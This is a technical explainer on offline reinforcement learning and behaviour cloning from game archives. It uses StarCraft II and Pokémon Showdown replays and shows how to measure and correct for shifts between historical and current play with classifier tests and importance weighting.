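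The paper mentions a remedy: a developer could give the policy the game version, which every record includes, as an input. The researchers already use MMR, a measure of player skill, in this way. During training, the policy receives the MMR of the player it is imitating, and when it plays, they set the MMR to the maximum so that it imitates the best players. A version input could similarly separate habits from before and after a patch, but it could not help with a version that has no recorded games.

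The skill filter also involved a trade-off between quality and quantity. A policy cloned from all 2.8 million records beat the game's "very hard" built-in opponent 84% of the time, while one cloned from only the roughly 65,000 records of players rated above 6,000 won 65%. Training on all the records and then briefly on wins by players rated above 6,200 worked best, winning 89%. A similar method might work for old and new games, with long training on the whole archive followed by short training on recent matches, but the paper does not test that.

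### How the policies learn from the records

All the policies start from behaviour cloning. The offline actor-critic method then uses results to improve on the clone. It first learns a value function V, which estimates from a position how the game will end for the player who recorded it. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. For each recorded action, it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s and s′ are the positions before and after the action, r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If δ is positive, the position turned out better than expected, and training makes the action more likely. If it is negative, the action becomes less likely. Each change is also multiplied by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the clone's, so actions that the new policy has nearly abandoned count for little.

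The value function stays fixed after it has learned from the records. When the researchers let it change along with the policy, performance rose and then fell as the policy's play grew less like that of the recorded players. Methods that estimate a value for every possible action did no better than the clone, and deep Q-learning, the best-known of them, never beat the very hard opponent.

Another policy, based on DeepMind's MuZero, adds a search during play without changing the clone's training. It takes about 20 likely actions from the clone, uses a learned model to predict what would follow, and favors those that lead to high-value positions.

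Both methods rely on V, which predicts the eventual winner, much like the Dota 2 models, and is correct at 72% of recorded steps. But V reflects how games went for the recorded players against the opponents of their time. If a patch or a new strategy makes a certain army weaker, V will still rate it at its old strength, and the policy will keep building it. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, staying close to the recorded players does not correct this.

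### What seven fixed opponents can and cannot measure

Mathieu and colleagues test each policy against seven opponents: the very hard built-in bot, which is the strongest that does not cheat, and six reference policies trained on the replays. They report an Elo rating, with the built-in bot set at 1,000, and a measure called robustness. The paper's formula defines robustness as one minus the lowest win rate against any of the seven, which would give better policies lower scores. The published numbers only make sense as the lowest win rate, so the table below labels them that way.

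| Policy | Lowest win rate | Elo | Win rate against very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero clone with search | 50% | 1578 | 95% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic (a variant with reweighted updates) | 43% | 1563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 43% | 1548 | 98% |
| Clone, then further training on top players' wins | 36% | 1485 | 95% |
| MuZero clone without search | 30% | 1425 | 92% |
| Clone | 25% | 1380 | 88% |
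| AlphaStar's 2019 clone, all races | 8% | 1171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar's final 2019 version | 100% | 2968 | 100% |

The three policies that use offline reinforcement learning win 90% to 93% of games against the 2019 AlphaStar clone that was trained to play all three races, as the benchmark requires. A stronger 2019 version used a separate network for each race and was trained further on top players' games. Its Elo of 1545 is about the same as the new policies'. AlphaStar's final version, which also learned by playing, is much stronger than all of these.

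Testing against several opponents is better than testing against one. The plain actor-critic has the best result against the built-in opponent, but the MuZero policy with search has the highest Elo and the highest worst case. That worst case is 50%, which is what a policy would score against a copy of itself, so none of the other six seems to be a harder opponent than a copy would be.

None of this measures how the policies would do against people playing today. Six of the seven opponents learned from the same replays as the policy under test, and the seventh follows a script. If players have since adopted a new opening, none of the seven will use it except by accident, so a policy could lose badly to that opening and keep the same rating. Robustness has the same limit because it is the worst case among those seven opponents. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that a wide panel of human players,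 including professionals, would probably be the most informative test and the most difficult to run. They chose fixed opponents as a compromise, which lets a researcher repeat the test years later and know that any difference comes from the policy.

### StarCraft II and live opponents since 2025

StarCraft II researchers have recently moved towards agents built on language models, but they still test them mostly against the game's built-in opponents. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) trains a small language model on about 110,000 examples from human games and reports win rates by difficulty level. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests against levels 5 and 6. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) goes up to level 7, the highest at which the built-in opponent doesn't cheat, and varies the opponent's style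 at random. This variation guards against a policy that has learned to beat only one style, but the publisher programmed all the styles.

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) also plays agents against each other to calculate Elo ratings, with five games for each pairing and race. These ratings, like those in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, are relative to the agents in the pool. The 2025 paper's fine-tuned model won 71% of games at level 6 and 73% at level 7. The 2023 policies won 95% to 98% at the top non-cheating level after offline reinforcement learning, although the game settings differ.

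The Generals.io project tested its agent on the game's live ranked ladder in 2026, against people using current strategies under the current rules. This gives direct evidence about the players an agent will face, which no fixed set of opponents can provide. However, nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the players on the ladder will have changed.

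## Pokémon: what a decade of saved battles records

Records of Pokémon battles leave out much of what the players knew, unlike StarCraft II replays, which contain what each player could see, and Dota 2 match records, which list every hero. Researchers have to guess the missing details before they can train a policy on the battles, and wrong guesses cause errors separate from any change in how people play.

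### Designing a team, then playing it

In competitive Pokémon, two players bring teams of six creatures, each with an item, an ability and up to four moves. Each player has one Pokémon on the field at a time. On most turns, both players choose at the same time either to use one of the active Pokémon's moves or to switch to a teammate, so each has at most nine options. A Pokémon with no health left faints, and a player whose whole team has fainted loses. Chance plays a large part, since attacks can miss and some effects work only some of the time.

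Pokémon Showdown simulates each generation of the commercial games separately and divides each generation into tiers, which have their own rules about the Pokémon that players may use. OverUsed (OU) is the most popular tier, while NeverUsed (NU) is for Pokémon that people rarely choose in higher tiers. Grigsby and colleagues treat each tier of each generation as its own pair of games, in which players first design a team and then play it. Players design their teams before they know whom they will face, so they prepare for the threats they expect. They can build billions of teams, of which perhaps many thousands are competitive.

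A battle is a game of hidden information, in which players learn an opponent's item, ability or move only when it affects the battle. If a certain Pokémon usually carries one of two moves but rarely both, seeing one makes the other less likely. Players also try to predict what the opponent will do on the same turn, because a move that would win the game may be safe only if the opponent switches. From Generation 5 onwards, Showdown reveals both line-ups before the battle starts. Grigsby and colleagues chose the first four generations, where Showdown doesn't reveal the line-ups in advance.

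All these inferences depend on knowing what players currently bring. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a metagame that shifts continuously as players develop new strategies and the game's governing body moves Pokémon between tiers.

### How a spectator's log becomes a player's record

The original Metamon dataset contains more than 475,000 battles from 2014 to September 2024, covering four tiers in each of the first four generations. Each battle yields two trajectories, one for each player's sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The dataset therefore has about 950,000 trajectories with 38 million timesteps, or roughly 40 decisions per trajectory.

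Showdown saves each battle as a spectator would see it, without either player's hidden information. Grigsby and colleagues therefore reconstruct each player's view in four steps, which they illustrate with a Generation 4 NU battle from July 2018.

1. **Simulate the spectator's view.** A program works through the log turn by turn and keeps a running list of what each team has revealed. On the first turn, one player's Piloswine knocks out an Electrode with the move Earthquake, then loses 9% of its health to its item, a Life Orb. The program can now list one of Piloswine's moves and its item. On the next turn the player switches to Politoed, which is unharmed by a water attack, so its ability must be Water Absorb.
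2. **Infer the rest.** At the end of the battle, the program fills the gaps in the team using usage statistics, the community's counts of what players bring.
3. **Fill the details back into earlier turns.** Real players know their own teams from the start, so the program adds the completed team to every turn from the first. It does this only for the player whose view it is reconstructing. On the first turn of the example, the record lists all of that player's moves but gives Electrode's item and ability as unknown.
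4. **Convert the result.** The program puts the trajectory into the format that the policy will receive in live games. Each turn becomes 87 words of text and 48 numbers. They describe only the opponent's active Pokémon, so the policy has to remember the others.

The finished record looks complete, but most of the moves in this example are guesses.

| Pokémon | Moves seen in the battle | Moves filled in afterwards |
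|---|---|---|
| Piloswine | Earthquake | Avalanche, Stealth Rock, Stone Edge |
| Politoed | Surf, Protect | Encore, Perish Song |
| Magneton | Substitute, Flash Cannon, Thunderbolt | Explosion |
| Magmortar | Focus Blast | Fire Blast, Flamethrower, Sleep Talk |
| Jynx | None | Focus Blast, Grass Knot, Lovely Kiss, Nasty Plot |
| Haunter | None | Shadow Ball, Sludge Bomb, Substitute, Thunderbolt |

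The battle revealed 7 of the team's 24 moves. The program guessed the other 17, along with three of the six items and two of the six abilities. The player made only 26 decisions in this battle, below the average of 40, and longer battles usually reveal more.

### Moves the player may never have had

On the first turn of the reconstructed battle, the player appears to choose Earthquake over Avalanche, Stealth Rock and Stone Edge. If the real Piloswine did not know Stealth Rock, the player did not reject it. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may have made the recorded choice only because the alternatives in the dataset were not available.

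These errors may not cancel out over many battles. Suppose 50 of 100 players give a Pokémon a certain move, and 40 of those 50 use it during the battle. The move never appears in the other 60 records, and only 10 of those players had it. A program that filled it in at the overall rate of 50% would give it to 30 of the 60. The data would show that 40 of the 70 players with the move used it, or 57%, when the true figure is 80%. A policy cloned from these records would use the move too rarely. A better guess would consider that a player who has a useful move will probably use it. Grigsby and colleagues describe their method as sampling from historical statistics and expect more sophisticated inference to improve it.

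The log can also leave out a player's action. If a sleeping or paralysed Pokémon fails to act, spectators don't learn which move its owner selected. These cases are too common to discard, so Grigsby and colleagues filled in the missing actions with the predictions of a small cloned policy. They later switched to a more accurate predictor and retrained two small policies on the same battles, one by cloning and one by offline reinforcement learning. The clone improved so much that it did better against scripted opponents than a clone with 13 times as many parameters trained on the old predictions. The reinforcement learning policy showed no clear change, probably because it can give less weight to poor actions.

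In some situations even a careful guess is impossible, and the program discards the trajectory. Grigsby and colleagues consider these cases rare and their checks perhaps too cautious. But collecting more battles will not supply the missing situations, because the same checks will reject them. Grigsby and colleagues also left out how many times a player can still use each move, which human players can see, because replays give unreliable counts. This omission contributes to what they call the most noticeable flaw of their final policies, losing long battles by running out of moves.

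All of these errors would occur even in an archive of yesterday's battles. UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, the project's code page, therefore recommends pretraining on replays, then training further on games the agent plays itself, where its own team and actions are known exactly.

### Which battles survived

For most of the period, a battle entered the archive only if somebody saved it. Tournament games probably overrepresent strong players, while battles that people saved because something funny happened overrepresent unusual events. The archive does not show how common either kind was among all the battles played then.

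According to the Metamon page for the raw replays, few battles survive from 2021 to 2024, probably because Showdown's replay database failed. When the site recovered the ladder games, it made them private by default, so most of the battles still public from those years come from tournaments. Those years should most resemble current play, because they are the last before the original dataset's cutoff, but they have the fewest surviving battles and the sample least like the ladder. A difference between battles from 2019 and 2023 could mean that players changed, or only that the later sample has more tournament games.

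Grigsby and colleagues have since started downloading new battles during the 15 minutes before Showdown deletes them, whether or not a player saves them. This improves the archive, but it can't recover old battles that nobody saved. By May 2025 the raw archive held 544,000 battles from the first four generations, so at most about 13% were additions to the original 475,000. The archive grew to 2.68 million battles by May 2026, but 1.2 million of those are Generation 9 battles that the project added all at once from surviving replays.

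The new method also creates a break in the data. If a strategy is less common in battles from 2025 than in those from 2015, players may have abandoned it, or players in 2015 may have been more likely to save games that featured it. Some of the new battles also involve Metamon's own agents, which played on the public ladder. A set of 50,000 battles that the project added in early 2025 includes many of these games. A researcher studying how people play would need to remove the agents' side of these games.

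### Team statistics from every year at once

Grigsby and colleagues inferred hidden details using all their usage statistics, from every year. They wrote that they were ignoring how team-building trends on Showdown change over time. A gap in a 2018 battle could therefore be filled with a move that became popular only in 2023, or one that players had dropped by 2016.

Pooling the years also makes the past look more stable than it was. Suppose 20% of players gave a Pokémon a certain move in the first half of the archive and 60% did in the second half, with equal numbers of battles in each. The pooled rate is 40%. If the program fills every gap at that rate, the move will appear in 40% of the guesses for both halves, although its true popularity tripled. Studies of changes in the metagame should count only details revealed in battle. Even those counts can be biased, because players reveal some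 moves more readily than others.

The project later began inferring teams from usage data together with the revealed teams in similar replays. The journal version of Grigsby and colleagues' paper describes this method, but the Metamon page for the reconstructed data lists it as an upgrade made in April 2025, after the version used in the paper's experiments. UT-Austin-RPL now also offers sets of teams from recent months for agents to play with, with the gaps filled from statistics for the right period and skill level. Better dating should reduce errors in the guessed details, but it would not make an old battle representative of current ones, because the players' actual moves would be unchanged.

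### The assumption that past and present play match

Grigsby and colleagues want a policy that does well against the people now on Pokémon Showdown, but they train it on battles going back to 2014. They write that this assumes past players used the same teams and styles as today's players, and just as often. They say of the assumption, "This is false, but it may be close enough". They think it is especially likely to be close enough in early-generation OU, which they call "optimized".

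There is good reason to expect these formats to change slowly, because the games are more than 15 years old and their remaining players form a small, experienced community with few casual players. Grigsby and colleagues also argue that team design converges towards an equilibrium, in which players have little to gain from switching to a different kind of team. There is less reason to expect slow change in the dataset's other tiers. According to the Metamon project, constant rule changes and small datasets made UU, NU and Ubers, a tier for the most powerful Pokémon, "a bit of an afterthought". The 2018 battle in the example was an NU game.

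Players of an old game can still change how they play. Professionals had studied Go openings for centuries when a corner pattern they had almost never played became the most common one within a few years. The paper doesn't measure how much early-generation OU has changed, so "close enough" is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

The policy's memory provides some protection because it covers the whole battle so far, which lets the policy correct a wrong initial guess about an opponent. Suppose a Pokémon has a defensive and an offensive version, and 80% are defensive in the archive but only 40% are among current players. If each clue is twice as likely to come from the offensive version, then by Bayes' rule each clue halves the odds that the Pokémon is defensive.

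| Clues seen | Chance it is defensive, starting from the archive | Chance it is defensive, starting from current play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 11% | 2% |

After one clue, a player who relied on the archive would still expect the defensive version, although the offensive one is three times as likely. After five clues, the two estimates nearly agree. Metamon's network doesn't calculate these probabilities explicitly, but training rewards it for behaving as if it did. An outdated expectation should therefore do the most harm early in a battle, or when an opponent reveals little. It may also do more harm in Generation 4, where many Pokémon can knock out an opponent with a single move, than in the first two generations, where longer battles leave more time to gather clues.

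### How policies trained only on the archive did against people

Grigsby and colleagues tested their policies on Showdown's public ladder between late December 2024 and late March 2025. Two of those with published ladder records had learned only from the reconstructed human battles. One was a clone with 15 million parameters. The other was the large policy, with 200 million parameters, which they trained by offline reinforcement learning. Its training gives each recorded action the weight

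w = exp(β × A), with β = 0.5,

within fixed limits. A is the advantage, the estimated return of the recorded action minus the average estimated return of the actions the policy would choose itself. Actions that seem better than the policy's usual choice count for more, and the rest count for less. The large policy learns only from actions in the records and, like the StarCraft II policies, it favors what worked against past opponents.

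In OU, the large policy's GXE ranged from 41% to 58% across generations. In Generations 1 and 2, it was more likely than not to beat a randomly chosen player. Grigsby and colleagues describe it as an intermediate player; the best human players have a GXE between 74% and 90%. The policy's result is impressive given that it had never played a game during training, especially since its opponents had chosen to play an old and difficult format.

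| OU battles, wins–losses | Small clone | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 54–66 | 72–60 |
| Generation 2 | 20–63 | 49–56 |
| Generation 3 | 25–50 | 68–67 |
| Generation 4 | 41–59 | 32–42 |

GXE is a better measure than win rate, because Showdown tends to match players with opponents of similar rating. In Generation 2 the large policy lost more games than it won, yet its GXE was above 50%. The records are also a poor way to compare cloning with reinforcement learning, because the two policies differ in size as well as training method.

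The ladder results show that training on old, partly guessed battle records can produce a competent player. Grigsby and colleagues did not train a matching policy on an equal number of recent battles, so we can't tell how much current data would have improved the player. A policy with a GXE of 50% might have lost nothing from the age of its data, or it might have reached 60% with current data.

Several other things could have held the large policy back. The archive includes players of every skill level, and some of their recorded options and actions are guesses. On the ladder, the policy used only about 10 to 20 sample teams per format, which experts had mostly designed for beginners. Adding artificial games to the training data improved later policies before the project added any newer human battles, so the archive's age can't explain the whole gap to the best players.

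The large policy did better in Generations 1 and 2, which would fit with longer battles giving it time to correct outdated expectations. But the generations also differ in how much data the archive holds, how much luck affects the result and how far the best players are ahead of the rest, so comparing them doesn't settle the matter either.

The test also took place only three to six months after the archive ended, so it couldn't show how the same policy would fare after several more years of change. To measure directly how much a policy loses by training on older battles, researchers would need to train at least two policies in the same way on equal numbers of battles from different years, then test them with the same teams against the same pool of players. That comparison would be difficult with this archive because the surviving battles from 2021 to 2024 come mostly from tournaments.

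## How to compare an old game archive with current play

Training matched policies on battles from different years takes a lot of time and computing, so it makes sense to start by comparing old games with a sample of current ones. Such a sample exists for Pokémon Showdown, because Metamon now downloads new battles whether or not anyone saves them.

### Choosing the current population

The developer has to decide which dates, format and skill level count as current play, ideally before looking at any results, to avoid the temptation to choose the months that look most like the archive. Smogon makes a similar choice when it moves Pokémon between tiers. *Usage-Based Tier Update for April 2025* (Marty, 2025) used figures from January, February and March, weighted each month equally, and took the OU statistics from the 1695 rating level. Three months is a sensible compromise, because a single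 month could reflect a brief fad and a full year could include outdated play.

Tournament games need more care with dates. *Your one-stop shop for GSC OU statistics* (Siatam, 2026) collects 19,194 tournament replays of Generation 2 OU from January 2015 to April 2026. The number of games rises and falls with the yearly tournament calendar, so Siatam recommends averaging over at least 12 months. A developer who wants a shorter window can compare it with the same months of earlier years.

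Skill is harder to hold constant because the meaning of a rating can change. While Grigsby and colleagues were testing their policies in Generation 1 OU, a tournament required top players to make new accounts, which started with low ratings, so for several weeks opponents at a given rating were stronger than usual. A player's percentile among active players is a safer measure, but it depends on who counts as active. Of the 5,095 usernames that played Generation 1 OU in February and March 2025, only 2,661 had played enough to have a valid GXE.

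### Counting teams and moves

The simplest comparison is how often players use each Pokémon, move and combination. Monthly figures from Smogon (2022) and Smogon (2026), almost four years apart, show how players used Cloyster, a common Pokémon in Generation 2 OU.

| Share of Cloyster with this move or teammate | August 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surf | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| Toxic | 70.7% | 70.4% |
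| Ice Beam | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| Snorlax as a teammate | 90.3% | 92.2% |
| Zapdos as a teammate | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Steelix as a teammate | 25.2% | 18.7% |
| Nidoking as a teammate | 23.0% | 16.3% |

The most common choices hardly changed, while some of the less common ones changed by about seven points. Tauros in Generation 1 OU was even more stable, with none of its five main moves changing by as much as two points between August 2024 (Smogon, 2024) and October 2025 (Smogon, 2025). These comparisons cover single Pokémon in single months, but they fit Grigsby and colleagues' guess that past and present play in these old formats are close enough.

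Generation 3 OU changed more. FJ2K reports in *ADV OU Usage Dashboard* that the share of Swampert with the move Refresh rose from about 12% in February 2024 to about 26% by October, and from 12% to about 50% among high-rated players. FJ2K uses Refresh as a marker for one team, which a player designed in 2021 or 2022 and others began copying after it did well in a 2024 tournament. In 2025 players developed a new attacking style called Slop, and its Registeel reached about 11% usage among high-rated players. Metamon's original archive ends in September 2024, so it has no games from when Slop was popular.

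Counting only Pokémon would have missed the change in the Refresh example, because Swampert appeared both before and after, but half of the best players' Swampert had a different set of moves. Counting exact teams is too detailed. The most common set of six Pokémon in Siatam's database accounts for only 2.15% of teams, so most exact teams are too rare to compare reliably. A workable approach is to group teams into broad types by their main Pokémon and moves, using the same grouping for both periods.

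Counts from replays also depend on how the games went. Siatam found that players who revealed more of their Pokémon were more likely to have lost, because they had to replace ones that fainted. A Pokémon that revealed more moves was more likely to have won. Golem's side won 51.1% of the games in which Golem appeared, but 58.8% of those in which it used both Rapid Spin and Explosion. If one period has more close games than the other, its teams will look more varied even if players brought the same ones. Comparing only the Pokémon that each player sends out first avoids this problem, because those are always visible.

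### From team counts to lost wins

An invented example with three types of team shows how many wins a change in team frequencies can cost.

| Team type | Share of old games | Share of current games | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The policy should win 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 59.5% of its games against the old mix and 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 53.5% against the current mix.

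The total variation distance measures the size of the shift. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies, which here is (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. This means 20% of the old games would need a different type of team to match the current mix. If the policy's win rate against each type stays the same, its overall win rate can change by at most the distance times the gap between its highest and lowest win rates. Here that limit is 0.20 × 30 = 6 points, and the overall win rate falls by the full 6 because the shift is entirely from the policy's easiest opponents to its hardest.

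If the policy won 55% of its games against every type, the same shift would not change its win rate. A large enough sample will also reveal differences that are too small to matter. The share of Tauros with Thunderbolt fell from 14.7% to 12.8%, based on more than 32,000 Tauros in each month. The drop is probably not due to chance, but even if every affected game turned from a certain win into a certain loss, the policy's win rate would fall by less than two percentage points.

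It is hard to tell in advance which differences will matter. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) changed the colours of objects or backgrounds in five simulated robot tasks. Two of the cloned policies did much worse, while the other three were hardly affected. Recolouring a can and the floor, for example, made one policy much worse, but recolouring a cube had little effect on another.

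Players can also change how they play while team frequencies stay the same. Suppose the old mix of 50/30/20 never changed, but players of type A learned to exploit one of the policy's habits and cut its win rate against them from 70% to 60%. The policy's overall win rate would drop from 59.5% to 54.5%, even though the total variation distance between the team mixes would be zero. FJ2K describes a real change of this kind in Generation 3. Players used to treat starting a battle with Dugtrio as a joke, but it became a serious option after a top player did it in a tournament. Counting whole teams would not reveal this change, so a developer should also compare what players do with the same teams.

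### Training a classifier to tell old games from new

A developer can't count every combination of Pokémon, moves and actions. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a more general method, training a model to guess which of two samples an example came from. For a game archive, the procedure has five steps.

1. Take equal numbers of old and current games and label each one.
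2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test games.
5. Calculate how often guessing would do as well.

If old and current games have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With n independent test games, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). For 1,000 games that is 1.6 percentage points, so guessing would exceed 52.6% only about 5% of the time.

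In the invented example, the best classifier using only the team type predicts "old" for type A, "current" for type C and either for type B, and is right 60% of the time. In general, with equal numbers of old and current games, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d) / 2, where d is the total variation distance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% therefore means that the distance is at least 0.20. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, such a classifier would give a significant result about 64% of the time with 100 test games and 89% of the time with 200. With about 27,000 test games, even a classifier with a true accuracy of 51% would usually give a significant result, which is another reason to look at the accuracy as well as its significance.

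The method can find combinations that nobody thought to count. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with only 20 hidden units to compare machine learning papers on different topics. With 138 to 394 test papers, it detected the difference in essentially every trial. When both samples covered the same topic, it raised a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. A developer can look at the games the classifier labels most confidently, or the features it relies on most, to see what has changed.

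The classifier test needs some of the data for training, so it cannot use the full sample to calculate the result, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out. This matters little for a large archive but could matter with only a few hundred current games. Unequal samples are also a problem. With 475,000 old battles and 5,000 current ones, a classifier that always answered "old" would be right 99% of the time. Taking equal numbers of each avoids this, and *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests adjusting the cutoff at which the classifier switches its answer.

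A classifier will also use clues that have nothing to do with play. The developer should remove dates, usernames and battle numbers, which go up over time. Differences in processing are harder to spot. According to the Metamon page for the reconstructed data, one version had a bug that left a placeholder word where some items and abilities should have been. A classifier could tell that version from a later one by the placeholder alone. The developer should therefore process both sets of games with the same software and compare only what the battles revealed.

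Two checks make the result easier to interpret. The classifier should score about 50% at telling apart two random halves of the old archive, and a higher score suggests a mistake in the procedure. Comparing two neighbouring years roughly shows how much the game normally changes in a year.

### Controlling for skill and saved games

Even a correctly detected difference may come from who is in each sample. If the old games come mostly from tournaments and the current ones from the ladder, a classifier may only be separating strong players from average ones. The developer should compare games within the same skill range, and tournament games only with other tournament games. Results can also differ by skill level. In FJ2K's figures, use of Refresh roughly doubled among all players but quadrupled among high-rated ones.

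To measure the effect of saving on recent games, a developer could download every battle from one month, wait until Showdown has deleted the unsaved ones, then train a classifier to tell the saved battles from the rest. Both groups come from the same month, so any difference between them is due to which games people saved. If this classifier is right 58% of the time and the one comparing old with current games is right 60% of the time, the apparent change over the years could be largely due to selection. This check works only if people saved games for similar reasons in the past, which nobody can verify because the unsaved battles are gone.

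### Splitting by battle, player and date

The classifier test assumes that the test examples are independent, but turns from the same battle are not, because they share the same two teams and players. If a battle's turns are split between training and testing, the classifier can succeed by recognising the battle. Splitting by turn also makes the result look more certain than it is. At 40 turns per battle, 10,000 turns come from only 250 battles. If the classifier is right or wrong about whole battles, the standard deviation of accuracy from guessing is 3.2 percentage points, but treating the turns as independent gives 0.5.

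The two Metamon files for each battle need to go on the same side of the split. Frequent players can also cause problems. One account took part in 1,131 of the games in Siatam's database, or about 6%. If that account's games were in both parts, a model could do well by learning one person's habits. The safest split assigns each player to either training or testing and drops battles between the two groups. If 80% of players go to training and opponents meet at random, this removes about a third of the battles. The split is easy to make because the file names contain the battle number, rating, date, result and a consistent pseudonym for each player. Some people may still end up in both groups, because many play under several usernames.

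To see whether the age of the data matters, the developer can split the archive by date and test a model on held-out games from before and after the cutoff, as Holzinger and Colletti did with non-game data. The developer can use recorded games to measure how often a clone predicts what the recorded player did, but not how often a new policy would have won, because the opponents' replies are fixed.

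Suppose a clone trained on old games predicts 60% of actions in held-out old games but only 54% in current ones. The drop may come from outdated training data, or current players may be harder to predict. To check, the developer can train a second clone on an equal number of current games and test it on the same current test games. A score of 54% would suggest that the age of the training data made no difference, while 60% would suggest that age explains the whole drop. Repeating the test with earlier cutoffs shows how quickly predictions go out of date, although the shortage of ladder games from 2021 to 2024 makes this difficult for Metamon's archive.

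How accurately a clone predicts actions is only a rough guide to how well it plays, because a few wrong predictions about decisive choices may hurt its chances of winning more than many wrong predictions about harmless ones.

### Reweighting the old games

If the developer knows the current frequencies, they can weight the old games to match them. A game's importance weight is how common its opponent's type is now divided by how common that type was in the archive. In the invented example, the weights are 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 for type A, 1 for type B and 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 for type C. The policy won 70%, 55% and 40% of its games against the three types, and weighting those games gives the correct current win rate of 53.5%.

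Weighting has a cost because the result depends more heavily on fewer games. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each game. For 1,000 old games, the weights add up to 500 × 0.6 + 300 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 500 × 0.36 + 300 × 1 + 200 × 4 = 1,280. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 1,280, or about 781. The weighted games give roughly as much information as 781 games from the current population would.

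A classifier can supply weights when there are too many kinds of game to count. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that a classifier's odds, multiplied by a known constant, equal the ratio of the two frequencies. With equal numbers of old and current games, a perfect classifier would give a type C game a two-thirds chance of being current, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the weight is 2, as before. A real classifier's probabilities will be less accurate, especially for rare games, where small errors can produce very large weights.

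Weighting cannot account for a type of team that is absent from the archive. Suppose a new type D makes up 10% of current games, while A, B and C keep their proportions within the other 90%. Calculating a weight for D would require dividing by its share of the archive, which is zero. The weighted archive still gives a win rate of 53.5%, but if the policy beats D only 20% of the time, the true rate is about 50.2%. Without any information about D, the developer can only say that the true rate is between 48.2% and 58.2%.

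A type that is very rare in the archive is almost as bad. If only one of 1,000 old games features D, that game gets a weight of 100 and accounts for a tenth of the weighted total. The effective sample size falls to about 90, even if nothing else in the mix changes. Collecting more games against D would then be better than relying on the weights.

### Imitating different opponents with OFF-FSP

Weights can change how recorded opponents appear to play, as well as which teams they appear to bring. In *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) use such weights to train a policy on a fixed dataset as if it had faced many opponents. Their method, OFF-FSP, aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so that the policy is hard for any opponent to exploit.

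OFF-FSP first estimates how likely the recorded players were to take each action in each situation. It then chooses an opponent to imitate and weights each record by the probability that this opponent would have made the choices leading up to it, divided by the probability that the recorded opponent would have made them. An offline reinforcement learning method uses the weighted data to learn a strong reply. OFF-FSP adds that reply to an average of the earlier policies, and the average becomes the next opponent to imitate. This process repeats for both players.

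Chen and colleagues use the same mix as the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, with 60% of games against rock and 20% each against paper and scissors. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning on this mix learns always to play paper. Imitating an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each would require weights of 1/3 for games against rock, 1 for games against paper and 3 for games against scissors. A learner using those weights would choose rock. The weighting would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 games to about 484.

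Weights can become extreme in longer games because each choice the opponent makes multiplies the weight by another factor. If the imitated opponent were 20% more likely than the recorded one to make each of 40 choices, the weight would be almost 1,500. Chen and colleagues make training more stable by drawing records in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying the training error by those weights. This doesn't add information, since a record drawn 1,500 times is still one record.

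Tests of OFF-FSP used two simplified poker games and a board game, with 10,000 recorded games in each dataset. Most datasets covered only part of the game. OFF-FSP's policies were usually the hardest to exploit, but behavior cloning did about as well when all the data came from experts.

They also tested it on a robot arm that defends three baskets against a human throwing a ball. The training data had 50 expert attempts and 150 poor ones, and only 11% of its throws went to the middle basket. Each policy then faced 20 throws at each basket.

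| Robot's success rate | Basket 1 | Basket 2 (middle) | Basket 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all the data | 55% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Clone of successful attempts | 45% | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 40% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| OFF-FSP | 80% | 75% | 90% | 82% |

OFF-FSP had the best average and the best worst case. It succeeded 49 times out of 60, compared with 41 out of 60 for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. That difference of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 8, so the average alone is weak evidence. The larger difference at basket 1 is more convincing, but with only 20 throws it is still imprecise.

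Coverage remains the main limit, because the proof that reweighting is equivalent to playing a new opponent assumes that the dataset contains every possible action in every situation. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Rock2, a move that works exactly like rock. The only recorded use of Rock2 is against scissors, so it appears to win every time. A learner that relies on these records always plays Rock2 and loses to paper. A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake by discounting moves with few records. But avoiding everything unfamiliar doesn't work either. In an earlier version of the paper, *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024), an equilibrium restricted to the recorded parts of a poker game was easy to exploit in the full game.

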